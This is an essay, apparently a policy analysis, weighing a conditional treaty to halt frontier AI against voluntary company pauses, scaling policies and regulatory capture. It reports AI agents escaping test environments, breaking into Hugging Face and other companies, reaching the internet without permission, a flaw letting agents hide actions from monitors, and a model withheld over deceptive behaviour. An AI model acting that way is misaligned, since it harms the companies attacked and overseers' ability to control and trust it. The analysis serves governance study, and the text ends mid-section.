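In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports both sides of the argument. A security alert led OpenAI to investigate on 19 July, and once the right people understood the activity, they began stopping the relevant test runs within hours. OpenAI connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the connection publicly on 21 July.

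As early as late May, a team inside OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant those observations were. They had the affected system repaired, and the tests resumed. Within days the agents had found new ways out. OpenAI accepted that some of the early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

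Those seven weeks are the best support in the 2026 record for the claim that people see warnings and don't act on them. The information hadn't reached anyone who both understood it and could stop the work, and nobody seems to have decided to ignore the danger. A treaty would add more points where a warning could stall, since a finding would have to pass through several institutes and governments.

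A company can also keep a warning to itself. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May during a test of its hacking abilities. Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. The treaty's auditors might have found out sooner, but only if they had access to test records as well as to the models.

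OpenAI has since adopted a rule that a treaty could copy. When its monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. They must therefore pause if they are still unsure, as the strict reading of the treaty would also require. The rule is much easier to accept for a single run inside one company than for a whole industry, because mistakenly pausing one run delays work by only an afternoon.

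#### The pauses that followed

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says this was costly and delayed frontier research. Smaller training runs and tests continued, and Fortune (2026) called it a pause of "some aspects" of training. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) also reported that OpenAI deactivated the unreleased model that had played a key role in the attack.

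Anthropic also paused some reinforcement learning. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) attributed the decision to agents that had taken unauthorised action on the internet from Anthropic's test environments. The two competitors had stopped part of their training within the same few weeks, though no law required it.

#### "Critical", then released

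Astra was a different case because the warning came from a threshold that OpenAI had set itself. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links a model's abilities to the safeguards it needs, rates hacking ability "Critical" when, for example, a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI paused internal work on the model only where that work did not meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

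To a pause advocate, this looks like the predicted failure, because a company announces that its model has reached the highest danger level on its own scale and the public can use it by the end of the week. OpenAI answers that the rating called for stronger safeguards, which it had spent weeks building. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. OpenAI also tested the models on difficult tasks where attacking the surrounding systems was a tempting alternative to doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked them in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. OpenAI limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

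If those results are right, the policy worked much as if-then commitments are supposed to. But OpenAI set the threshold, ran most of the tests and judged its own safeguards good enough. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI said the rewrite would extend its safeguards to cover training as well as release, so it may make the policy stricter.

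The Critical rating alone would not have met the treaty's trigger. The institutes, rather than OpenAI, would have had to decide whether the company's safeguards reduced the risk to an acceptable level. They might well have agreed with OpenAI, and it would then have been unclear whether moving the decision to them had made a difference.

#### September and after

OpenAI's broadest pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company stopped reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, then resumed on 1 October, 11 days later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research environments. They found previously unknown flaws, and some reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired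 the flaws before it resumed. This is a small counterexample to the prediction, made by some opponents of a pause, that nothing useful for safety would happen during one.

OpenAI decided for itself when to end the pause and announced the restart only on 23 October, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems in a separate review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. If a treaty left such checks to the developer, the developer could end the halt itself.

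In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, cited a New York Times report that the model had failed to meet safety standards. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This is the clearest case of a company withholding a model from the public because of a problem it found in the model's behaviour.

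The delay was short, though. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, less than two months later. It too has a Critical rating for hacking, and InfoCity reported that it is OpenAI's first public model with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with more monitoring and stricter filters. People who trust those measures can argue that OpenAI fixed a fault before selling the product, while pause advocates can point out that it crossed another of its own thresholds, in the area most relevant to loss of control, and continued development.

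Anthropic's delay of 30 November is the only one in the table that did not follow a warning. The company postponed its next model's pre-training, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities, from November until at least January (Lotz, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, 2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said this was to meet a higher standard of safety. Dozens of engineers moved from capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 other staff were due to follow (UA.News, *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence*, 2026). Smaller research runs continued, which Amodei admitted would make up for some of the delay.

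Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) noted that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The gap roughly measures how much more restraint Amodei thinks is right than his company will undertake alone.

### A promise weakened before it fell due

The closest precedent for a dormant obligation is Anthropic's former pledge to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. The pledge was part of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling more dangerous models, until Anthropic removed it in a February 2026 rewrite. Under the new version, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

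Anthropic argued that if it stopped while less careful companies carried on, those companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. In his November essay, Amodei rejected a general pause as "infeasible and undesirable" for related reasons. KTVU quotes him as saying that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He added that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

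Pause advocates often make a version of the argument about competitors themselves to explain why they want a treaty. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* compares the companies' situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither wants to slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage. A treaty that also bound competitors would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge. On this reading, the episode supports the case for a treaty because it shows why voluntary promises are not enough.

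Proponents of the treaty also face the problem that a promise to stop is easy to make while the danger is far away but gets harder to keep as the danger approaches. The party that made the promise has the strongest reason to change it just before it applies. Governments could withdraw, cut an institute's budget, or insist on a narrower meaning of "unacceptable risk". Other parties might object to some of this, but if two governments both wanted to continue, they could agree on a reinterpretation with little resistance.

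After Anthropic withdrew the pledge, it still paused some training in the summer and delayed its next model in November. A company can therefore stop without having promised to, but by withdrawing the pledge Anthropic removed a standard that others could hold it to. Amodei now says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI was impossible, but nobody outside the company can say what evidence would convince it of that.

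### What voluntary pauses can show about a binding duty

The record resolves some practical doubts by showing that companies can stop large training runs at short notice, keep some of them stopped for weeks and restart them later. Companies can also afford to do this, at least for short periods. Anthropic went public on 19 November, after months of incidents and partial pauses, and KTVU reported that it raised $81 billion, more than any company before it. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI was seeking new funding at a valuation of $1.25 trillion when it released GPT-6.2 Astra.

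The limits of the pauses are harder to interpret. Most of the training halts lasted days or weeks, and smaller work usually continued. Pause advocates take this as a forecast of how governments would behave. But a company that stops alone falls behind its rivals, which gives it a reason to keep the pause short. That reason would not apply in the same way to states that stopped together. To that extent, a treaty could achieve more than the voluntary pauses suggest.

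Companies' pauses probably overstate, in some ways, how readily a warning would lead to a halt under the treaty. The companies chose when to pause, what to exclude and when to resume, and mostly had problems that engineers could repair, such as a route to the internet. A halt under the treaty would come when an outside body thought a system might be beyond human control. Nobody might know how to fix that, so the halt could last for years. A company's willingness to lose 11 days is weak evidence that a government would accept a halt of that length, particularly if it suspected its rival of cheating.

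The political response in 2026 remained voluntary. On 29 September President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on superintelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord may produce better information about risks, but it can't oblige anyone to halt in response because it is voluntary.

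Amodei has since argued that only legislation can ensure that all companies comply. According to UA.News, his proposals for American law include risk assessments before each new training run and a regulator that could ban the release of a model that is too dangerous. That power would apply to release, and the June order applied to use, but a conditional treaty also requires governments to accept a power over training.

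In a closer test, a government would order a halt to training because of an institute's finding, the company would oppose it, and the halt would last until outsiders had confirmed that the danger was under control. The June order is the only case in which a company stopped against its will, and it concerned the use of two models. OpenAI's September pause covered training, but OpenAI began it voluntarily and decided when to end it.

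## Whether a dormant treaty makes racing respectable

Pause advocates also think a conditional treaty could do harm while it is dormant. They argue that states and companies win approval for carrying on now by agreeing to stop later. When Barten posted his TIME article online, one reader asked whether the idea was to "race to the brink and hope you can actually stop". If so, the treaty could be worse than none, because governments would feel they had dealt with the problem while companies kept racing.

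The objection combines three claims, and any of them could be true without the others:

- The treaty implies that current development is acceptable.
- Negotiating it uses up political will that an immediate halt needs.
- It lets developers reach the edge of losing control before anything binds them.

### The 2023 dispute over scaling policies

Critics first made this argument about responsible scaling policies, in which a company states the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to keep scaling up its models without better protections. METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the idea in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) and hoped that adopting such a policy would be "a strong and reliable signal" that a developer would notice the danger and react. Critics feared that the policies, which were meant to reassure people, would reassure them too much.

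Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who gave only the name Gabe made the charge most bluntly. They thought all progress towards AGI should already have stopped, and that many safety researchers privately agreed but publicly endorsed scaling policies instead. When they argued for stopping, people told them that most of the field disagreed and that there was "an acceptable way to continue scaling". They complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to make a moratorium look like the most extreme version of an extreme position.

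Leahy and Gabe's essay accused these researchers of lying, and several readers objected. One pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Another doubted that most safety researchers held the view the essay attributed to them. But the argument about legitimacy doesn't depend on dishonesty, because legislators may conclude that $15 is enough even if every campaigner is sincere.

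Other critics disliked the name because "responsible scaling" implies that scaling will continue. A participant in the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* also found the name misleading and would have preferred something like "conditional safety improving policy". Some critics expected companies to praise the ambitious policies the framework allowed but adopt weak ones. They expected policymakers to copy the weak ones into law because they couldn't tell the difference. They also objected to letting a careful company continue whenever it feared that reckless rivals would get ahead, since every company considers itself the careful one. Anthropic later gave much the same concern about rivals as its reason for dropping its pledge to pause.

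ControlAI objected mainly to the commitments being voluntary. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) called them an "inappropriate and insufficient" response to the risk of extinction and proposed a global cap on training compute. The objection to voluntary commitments doesn't apply to a binding treaty. Miotti and Wasil also wanted developers to show that risks were acceptable before running critical experiments, a requirement that resembles the strict reading of the conditional treaty.

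Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft its scaling policy, defended the approach in *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it, and so should campaign to have that condition written into scaling policies. He hoped companies would commit first and governments would then turn the commitments into law. The commitments would eventually block any model that might be capable of taking over until developers understood it well enough to rule out hidden aims. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* also supports the policies, arguing that they make a pause more likely, but doesn't accept them as a substitute for regulation.

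One respondent to Hubinger defended the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, had called for a six-month pause. The respondent said that governments were now developing the standards the institute had hoped for, but were "racing the un-paused technology". The respondent also argued that outsiders should decide whether a model is safe, because a company that pauses until it believes its model is safe is under competitive pressure to believe so quickly. The conditional treaty gives outsiders that decision, but it lets development continue while they prepare.

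Much of the dispute was about the fact that conditional commitments don't require anyone to stop what they are doing, which critics considered a flaw. Hubinger thought companies and governments would accept limits on future models because people give up possible future gains more easily than gains they already have. Other defenders made the same point about conditional pauses in general.

### Whether the treaty would imply approval

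No international agreement currently forbids large training runs, so the treaty would not legalise anything. Any approval of racing would have to come from the treaty's wording or from how outsiders see the institutes' decisions.

Barten's wording gives the critics some support. He wrote in TIME that all current AI was far below the level at which humans could lose control, and that the treaty could address the existential risk while "not unnecessarily obstructing AI development right now". That may well have been a fair judgement in November 2024, but if negotiators put something similar in a treaty, developers could keep quoting it long after the models had changed.

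The audits could cause a more lasting problem. A company could tell customers and legislators that official institutes had examined its model and let it continue. Many people would take this to mean that the model was certified safe, though the institute might mean only that it had found no proof of unacceptable risk. The British institute denies that its evaluations can certify safety. Under the permissive reading of the treaty, outsiders might also be unable to tell an ambiguous audit from a clean one.

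Negotiators could reduce this effect by stating in the treaty that the absence of a finding does not mean a system has been found safe, requiring institutes to publish their doubts with each result, and forbidding companies from advertising an audit as an endorsement. The strict reading would go further by requiring developers to make a safety case before they get permission. Even with these measures, ministers could still feel reassured by a treaty with the word "safety" in its title.

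A promise can make a developer look responsible even without a treaty. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer and former minister Lord Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. The statement may improve Google DeepMind's reputation, although it doesn't oblige the company to do anything. Hunt saw no sign that the companies could or would stop by themselves.

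It is also unclear how much more respectable a treaty could make frontier developers. By late 2026 they were already raising record sums from investors and had signed an accord with the president at the White House.

### Whether it uses up political will

Pause advocates fear that a conditional treaty would take the place of the halt they want. Governments have limited time for any one subject, and a government that has just signed an AI treaty may feel entitled to move on.

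Hubinger doubts that using influence leaves people with less of it. He cites research on American presidents which found that getting one law through Congress tends to make the next one easier to pass, because people come to see the president as someone who gets things done. By the same logic, an early agreement with obvious gaps could help its supporters fill those gaps later.

Some pause advocates also reject the idea of a fixed stock, but draw the opposite conclusion. They think a pause becomes more popular as more people hear about it, and that nobody can time a political demand to succeed at the last safe moment. They therefore argue that anyone who wants a pause, whether soon or later, has to ask for one now. On this view, campaigners who ask for a conditional treaty waste the chance to make the public familiar with the idea of an immediate halt.

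Supporters of a conditional pause can accept this as an argument for starting early. When the two sides debated it in 2023, both wanted regulation to begin at once, but they disagreed about whether to ban very large models until an international system was ready. Those who favoured the ban thought nobody could write a clear test for "too dangerous", so a simple cut-off had to come first. Their opponents replied that a ban on anything more powerful than GPT-4 also relies on a judgement about where the danger starts, and a rather crude one.

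The events of 2026 give some evidence that milder proposals do not drain political support from stronger ones. Most leading companies already had conditional policies, and several chief executives were calling for slower, "paced" development, but campaigns for a ban still made progress. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported bills in both the United States and Britain. According to Miotti, the British bill had cross-party support, and more than 70 parliamentarians backed it within three days of a public warning by a departing Anthropic engineer. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes Representative Ansari saying that action "can't wait until 2027".

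Introducing a bill is much easier than passing one, though. The AI agreement that President Trump and the leading companies signed that autumn was the voluntary White House accord. That fits the claim that weak measures replace strong ones, but it also fits the simpler explanation that stronger measures didn't have enough support.

Campaigners disagree about partial steps. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot", which applies directly to a treaty whose halt depends on a warning. The next day, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, published by the Future of Life Institute, welcomed calls for pacing and coordination but said the situation was urgent enough to need practical solutions too. When Barten proposed his treaty in 2024, someone who had worked with Miotti on an earlier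 policy plan offered their group's help in developing it, so they evidently didn't see the treaty as a threat to their own campaign.

### Whether anything binds before the edge

Audits, compute reporting and customer checks would apply as soon as the treaty came into force, so it is not literally true that nothing would bind developers before the edge. But these measures would mostly produce information. A developer could comply with all of them and still train new models as fast as it could afford to.

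The prospect of a halt might slow developers by making investment less attractive. Suppose a data centre costs $35 billion and would earn $10 billion a year for five years, for a profit of $15 billion. If a halt left it idle after three years, it would lose $5 billion. An investor who puts the chance of that at 10% still expects to make $13 billion, and would build it. The expected profit falls to zero only when the chance reaches 75%. A real halt would probably cost the investor less, because the data centre could keep running existing models.

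A treaty duty that is not yet in force slows only those who expect it to take effect. This is a problem for Barten's argument that sceptics can sign the treaty because they think AI will never trigger it, since sceptics who sign for that reason have no cause to slow down beforehand.

The treaty could also speed developers up. If a halt freezes everyone where they are, whoever is ahead when it starts stays ahead until it ends. A company that expected a halt in 18 months would have a reason to bring its next large training run forward, and so would a government that cared about being first. The effect would be strongest if everybody could see the trigger coming, for example if it were a published score.

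Treaty drafters could weaken this incentive by limiting how much training compute may grow each year, or by making developers wait between frontier models. Restrictions could also tighten in steps as models approached the trigger, so that nobody gained much by reaching it quickly. But the treaty would then slow development from the start, and some governments it was designed to attract might no longer sign.

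### What the critics would have instead

MIRI has published the most detailed alternative, a 15-article draft agreement from November 2025. MIRI's *Summary* describes a deal between the United States and China that other countries would join later. The deal would prohibit superintelligence outright and control the training and research that might lead to it.

Training above 10²² FLOP would need monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. The upper limit is less than a twentieth of the compute that the Existential Risk Observatory attributed to GPT-4, a model from 2023, so developers could not legally repeat its training. Post-training, the further training that improves a finished model, would have a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP. Existing AI applications could continue.

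Owners of more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move them into monitored facilities. The threshold is this low because a larger cluster could secretly reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations much faster. Sixteen chips, each running at half its peak of 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about two years to reach it, while a cluster ten times larger would take ten weeks.

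A technical body would monitor the permitted runs and could pause any it found alarming. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve each monitored run on site. This is stricter than the Observatory's network, in which each country's institute might judge its own models. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods and AI chips. A state could leave only after 12 months' notice, during which the others could act to stop it from keeping the means to build superintelligence.

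Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, believe this would be technically sufficient if governments implemented it today. They accept that the political will does not yet exist. MIRI therefore suggests reaching the agreement in stages:

1. The United States and China promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and research at home, and share limited information.
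2. They open secure channels between officials, disclose some capabilities and warn each other of major training runs.
3. They negotiate limits that each side can verify, and test the verification together.
4. They turn those limits into a binding agreement and persuade other countries to join.

Frontier training could continue through most of this sequence while governments signed documents. MIRI's route is therefore open to the same charge of making racing respectable, at least in its early stages. MIRI could reply that its stated goal is a halt, so nobody could mistake the early steps for approval. Supporters of a conditional treaty could make the same argument if the treaty declared that its signatories expect to need a halt, but this would make it harder to persuade sceptics to support it.

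Miotti's proposal is narrower. He wants a coalition of strong countries to ban superintelligence at home and deter others from building it, using the West's control over chips as leverage, and he explicitly doesn't want a global regulator. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence research institute, also favours prohibition first. It argues that the UK AI Security Institute cannot protect the country because it tests models only when companies agree. The conditional treaty would make testing compulsory, which answers part of this criticism, but not the complaint that testing is no defence once somebody has built a superintelligent system.

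Miotti would ban superintelligence but let other AI development continue. Somebody would have to decide which systems the ban covers, and developers could still race towards that limit. MIRI avoids much of this problem by setting its limits far below current models.

### Shutdown or controlled takeoff

Other people worried about superintelligence want to slow its development without stopping it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported a proposal from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. In a "controlled takeoff", governments would set the pace, and developers would build the most capable AI they could confidently control, then use it for safety research. They would scale up further only with a credible safety case.

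| Proposal | Frontier training at the start | What would change that |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional treaty | Continues, with audits | Institutes find an unacceptable risk, and it stops |
| Controlled takeoff | Continues at a controlled pace | Developers make a credible safety case, and it advances |
| MIRI's draft | Stops above 10²⁴ FLOP | The parties agree to revise the limits |
| Miotti's ban | Continues, except towards superintelligence | No trigger, since the ban applies at once |

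Supporters of a shutdown and supporters of a controlled takeoff have argued about how different their plans are. The shutdown side thinks the difference is small, because both plans first have to bring the race under control, and governments that had done everything a controlled takeoff requires would be only two or three steps from a full halt. Shutdown supporters also expect to build superintelligence eventually, after much more preparation.

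Their opponents think a halt of several decades would be fragile. One had taken part in war games about such arrangements and reported that the arrangements often broke down. He also wanted safety researchers to have more capable models to study and use as assistants, and feared that a ban on AI research would slow them. A shutdown supporter answered that researchers who needed more computing power could apply to the international body for it. The underlying disagreement is whether AI can do the hard parts of safety research before it becomes too dangerous to trust.

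The two sides disagreed less about what was politically achievable. The supporter of a controlled takeoff thought a shutdown was probably somewhat harder to achieve, but not obviously so, because people who dislike the technology might prefer a shutdown to a plan that involves automating much of the economy.

The conditional treaty doesn't fit easily into this agreement, because the other two plans control the pace from the start, while this one lets developers set it until the treaty is triggered. If a controlled takeoff is two or three steps from a shutdown, the treaty is at least one step further away.

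### The reply that the alternative is no treaty at all

Defenders of conditional commitments think their critics are making the wrong comparison, because frontier development is going on anyway and a treaty that fails to stop it immediately hasn't caused it. They see little sense in opposing an improvement because people might mistake it for a full solution. The critics answer that the treaty isn't an improvement if people do make that mistake.

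This disagreement depends partly on how likely the treaty is to work, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a campaign for an immediate halt has a 5% chance of success, and a halt would prevent a catastrophe 80% of the time. The campaign then has a 4% chance of preventing the catastrophe. Now suppose that proposing the conditional treaty lowers the chance of an immediate halt to 3%, but the treaty has a 15% chance of being adopted. If the treaty works 30% of the time, the total chance is 3% × 80% + 15% × 30% = 6.9%, which is clearly better. If it works only 10% of the time, the total is 3.9%, slightly worse than not proposing it.

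With these numbers, the treaty is worth proposing if it works at least 11% of the time. The legitimation argument depends heavily on whether the trigger would come early enough and whether governments would obey it. Someone who thinks the treaty would almost never work should object to even a small loss of support for a halt. The calculation also leaves out any speedup in AI development before the trigger, which would count against the treaty.

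Proponents can also point out that an immediate halt needs much of the same machinery. MIRI's draft relies on chip tracking, reports of large training runs, inspectors and a technical body that can examine models, and the Observatory's treaty would set up versions of most of these. With these in place, governments that later decided to stop before the trigger could do so faster than if they had spent the intervening years arguing about whether to stop. The overlap isn't complete, because the Observatory's treaty doesn't restrict research or require owners to move small clusters of chips into monitored facilities.

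### What evidence would settle it

The best test would compare developers that accepted a dormant duty with similar developers that didn't, and check whether the first group's spending and training runs then sped up or slowed down. Nobody seems to have done this, and company data wouldn't allow a good comparison, because only three of the twelve leading companies lack capability thresholds and those three probably differ from the rest in other ways. AI progress has sped up since companies began adopting scaling policies in 2023, but better methods and far more money could explain that on their own.

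If governments signed a treaty, another test would be what listed companies told their investors. These companies generally have to disclose serious risks to their business, so their filings would show whether they expected a halt to cost them money. A sudden rush to start large training runs as models approached the trigger would be evidence that the treaty was speeding companies up.

The claim about political will is easier to check, because legislators explain their decisions. If they often cited companies' commitments as a reason to reject stricter laws, the critics would have a strong case. Leahy and Gabe's account of their conversations is evidence of this kind, but it comes from campaigners and doesn't show that any government changed its decision.

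Lobbying records may be more reliable than what companies say in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on the "long history of tech companies messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals to require outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards governments did not yet require, including a policy for reporting serious incidents.

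If Bores is right, companies can gain credit for promising restraint while resisting rules that would enforce it. But the rules he accuses OpenAI of resisting are similar to those the conditional treaty would impose from its first day. A company that expected audits to make it look respectable would be unlikely to spend money fighting them.

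## Whether the deciding body could be captured

Opponents of regulation expect someone to exploit the institutes, because anyone who could influence them would have a say in which companies may train frontier models. They first made this argument against proposals to license AI developers, under which a regulator decides who may build a powerful model. On the strict reading of the treaty, developers must convince the institutes that a model is safe, which would give the institutes much the same power as a licensing agency. On the permissive reading, the institutes could stop a developer only after finding danger, so capturing them would give less control over developers.

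### The theory of capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve a particular interest instead of the public. The idea goes back to the economist George Stigler, who argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and design it for their own benefit. He never used the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in their chapter on the article.

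Stigler argued that established firms with political influence prefer barriers to new competitors over subsidies, because new firms would arrive to share a subsidy. He pointed out that the American airline regulator had admitted no new major carriers since its creation in 1938. Producers tend to win contests over regulation because they are few and well organised, while consumers are many and know little about the rules they pay for. ProMarket (2021) traces this part of the argument to Mancur Olson's work on collective action.

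Bruce Yandle, an economist who reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s, found that company representatives sometimes worried he would succeed in abolishing costly rules. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) with the example of laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support the laws on moral grounds, which gives the laws a respectable justification, and bootleggers support them because they sell more illegal alcohol when the bars are shut.

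The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) applied the idea of "Baptists and bootleggers" to AI in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. His Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and his bootleggers are companies that would profit from rules that keep out competitors. In an interview reported by Fortune (2023), he said that big AI companies want a "government-protected cartel". His firm, a16z, repeated the charge against AI advocacy groups in *The Precautionary Empire*, which describes them as a mixture of idealists and opportunists.

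Andreessen's firm invests in start-ups that such rules might burden, so it has its own financial interest, though this doesn't make him wrong. AI is a poor fit for Stigler's account of organised producers facing an unorganised public, because the firm runs a political programme on behalf of start-ups and safety campaigners are organised too.

Stigler's claim is also too sweeping. A critic in ProMarket thinks he "overclaims" by saying that industries acquire regulation "as a rule". Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's more moderate view that a rule can improve safety and still favour large firms, as when drug trials cost more than a small company can easily afford. If the treaty's audits cost a developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 20% for one earning $100 million.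 The audits would favour the larger company even if nobody had captured the deciding body.

### Leading companies could turn the trigger on their rivals

For a leading company to use the treaty against a smaller one, several things have to happen:

1. The company influences how the institutes set the compute threshold, choose tests or judge evidence.
2. Those choices count against the rival's model but not its own.
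3. The institutes find that the rival's model poses an unacceptable risk.
4. The rival's government enforces the halt.

A leading developer could probably influence where the threshold is set. Scholefield and colleagues leave that decision to the institutes, which would naturally ask the leading developers for advice, since few other people know as much about frontier models.

Stigler's study of truck weight limits shows how an industry can use a technical number against a competitor. In the early 1930s, trucks were taking short-distance freight from American railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck to carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Across the country, Stigler found looser limits in states where railways mostly carried freight long distances and had less to fear from trucks. But he also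 found looser limits where the roads were better, as one would expect if officials were trying to protect the roads. A threshold can serve a public and a private purpose at once, so outsiders may find it hard to tell whether anyone has captured the body that set it.

It would be harder to design a trigger that catches only smaller rivals. Compute thresholds and capability tests normally catch the largest models first, and those belong to the leading companies. Those companies would need a different requirement, such as a security standard that only a large company can afford, or a finding that a model is too dangerous for the public to download. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) warns that safety rules could leave the most powerful AI to groups rich enough to train it or unscrupulous enough to steal it.

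A company that captured the deciding body could use it to halt a competitor's model. Treaty drafters could make this form of capture less attractive by requiring every halt to cover all models above the same level, because such a halt would also stop the company's own frontier training.

Regulation doesn't always favor large companies. Stigler thought small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. Under the American oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refineries received quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest received 3.8%.

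#### The same capture could mean that no halt ever comes

A leading company would probably prefer no halt at all. Its ideal treaty would combine expensive audits, which burden smaller developers, with a trigger so high that its own training never stops. It could get this without a false finding against anyone if the institutes just asked for a little more evidence each time a result looked worrying.

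Pause advocates fear that captured institutes would keep testing and publishing reports but pass every model. A start-up could complain that the treaty protected a cartel, a pause advocate could complain that it did nothing about the danger, and both could be right about the same institute.

Opponents of regulation conclude from the risk of capture that nobody should have the power to order a halt. Pause advocates can instead conclude that a halt shouldn't depend on anyone's judgement of risk, which supports a fixed limit like the one in MIRI's draft. A company can still lobby governments to raise a fixed limit, but it can't get an exception by persuading an official that its model is safe.

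### Governments could use it against competitors or exempt their armed forces

A government could capture the institute it funds by appointing a loyal director, cutting the budget until the staff cooperated, or telling the institute what to investigate. Officials could then press it to rule against a foreign model on weak evidence, or refuse to recognise the results of a foreign institute that had cleared the model.

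A government would find it difficult to use its AI institute's findings to force a halt in another great power. The institute may get full access only to models from its own country, so its case against a foreign model would often be easy to dispute. The foreign government would also have to carry out the halt, and would be unlikely to do so if it thought the finding was political. The method would work better against a developer in a smaller country that depended on American chips and would lose too much by refusing.

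A government could protect its own military project with much less effort. Scholefield and colleagues say only that the treaty would "ideally" cover military models. A defence ministry could classify the project and deny the institute's staff the clearance they needed to test it, even if the institute's findings on every other model were honest.

Yandle, who was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) when he wrote, collected evidence that politicians also influence regulators less openly. One study he cites found that the FTC's behaviour followed how liberal or conservative its congressional oversight committees were. Another found that the agency was less likely to act against companies based in those committee members' districts. Similarly, an American institute might be more lenient with American companies than with Chinese ones, and a Chinese institute might do the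 reverse.

Carlsmith worries about the opposite problem, an international authority with too much power over states, and doubts that anything like a world government would be desirable even if it greatly reduced the risk from AI. The conditional treaty partly addresses this concern by leaving enforcement to national governments, though this also gives those governments more chances to favour their own side.

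### People convinced of extreme risk could staff it

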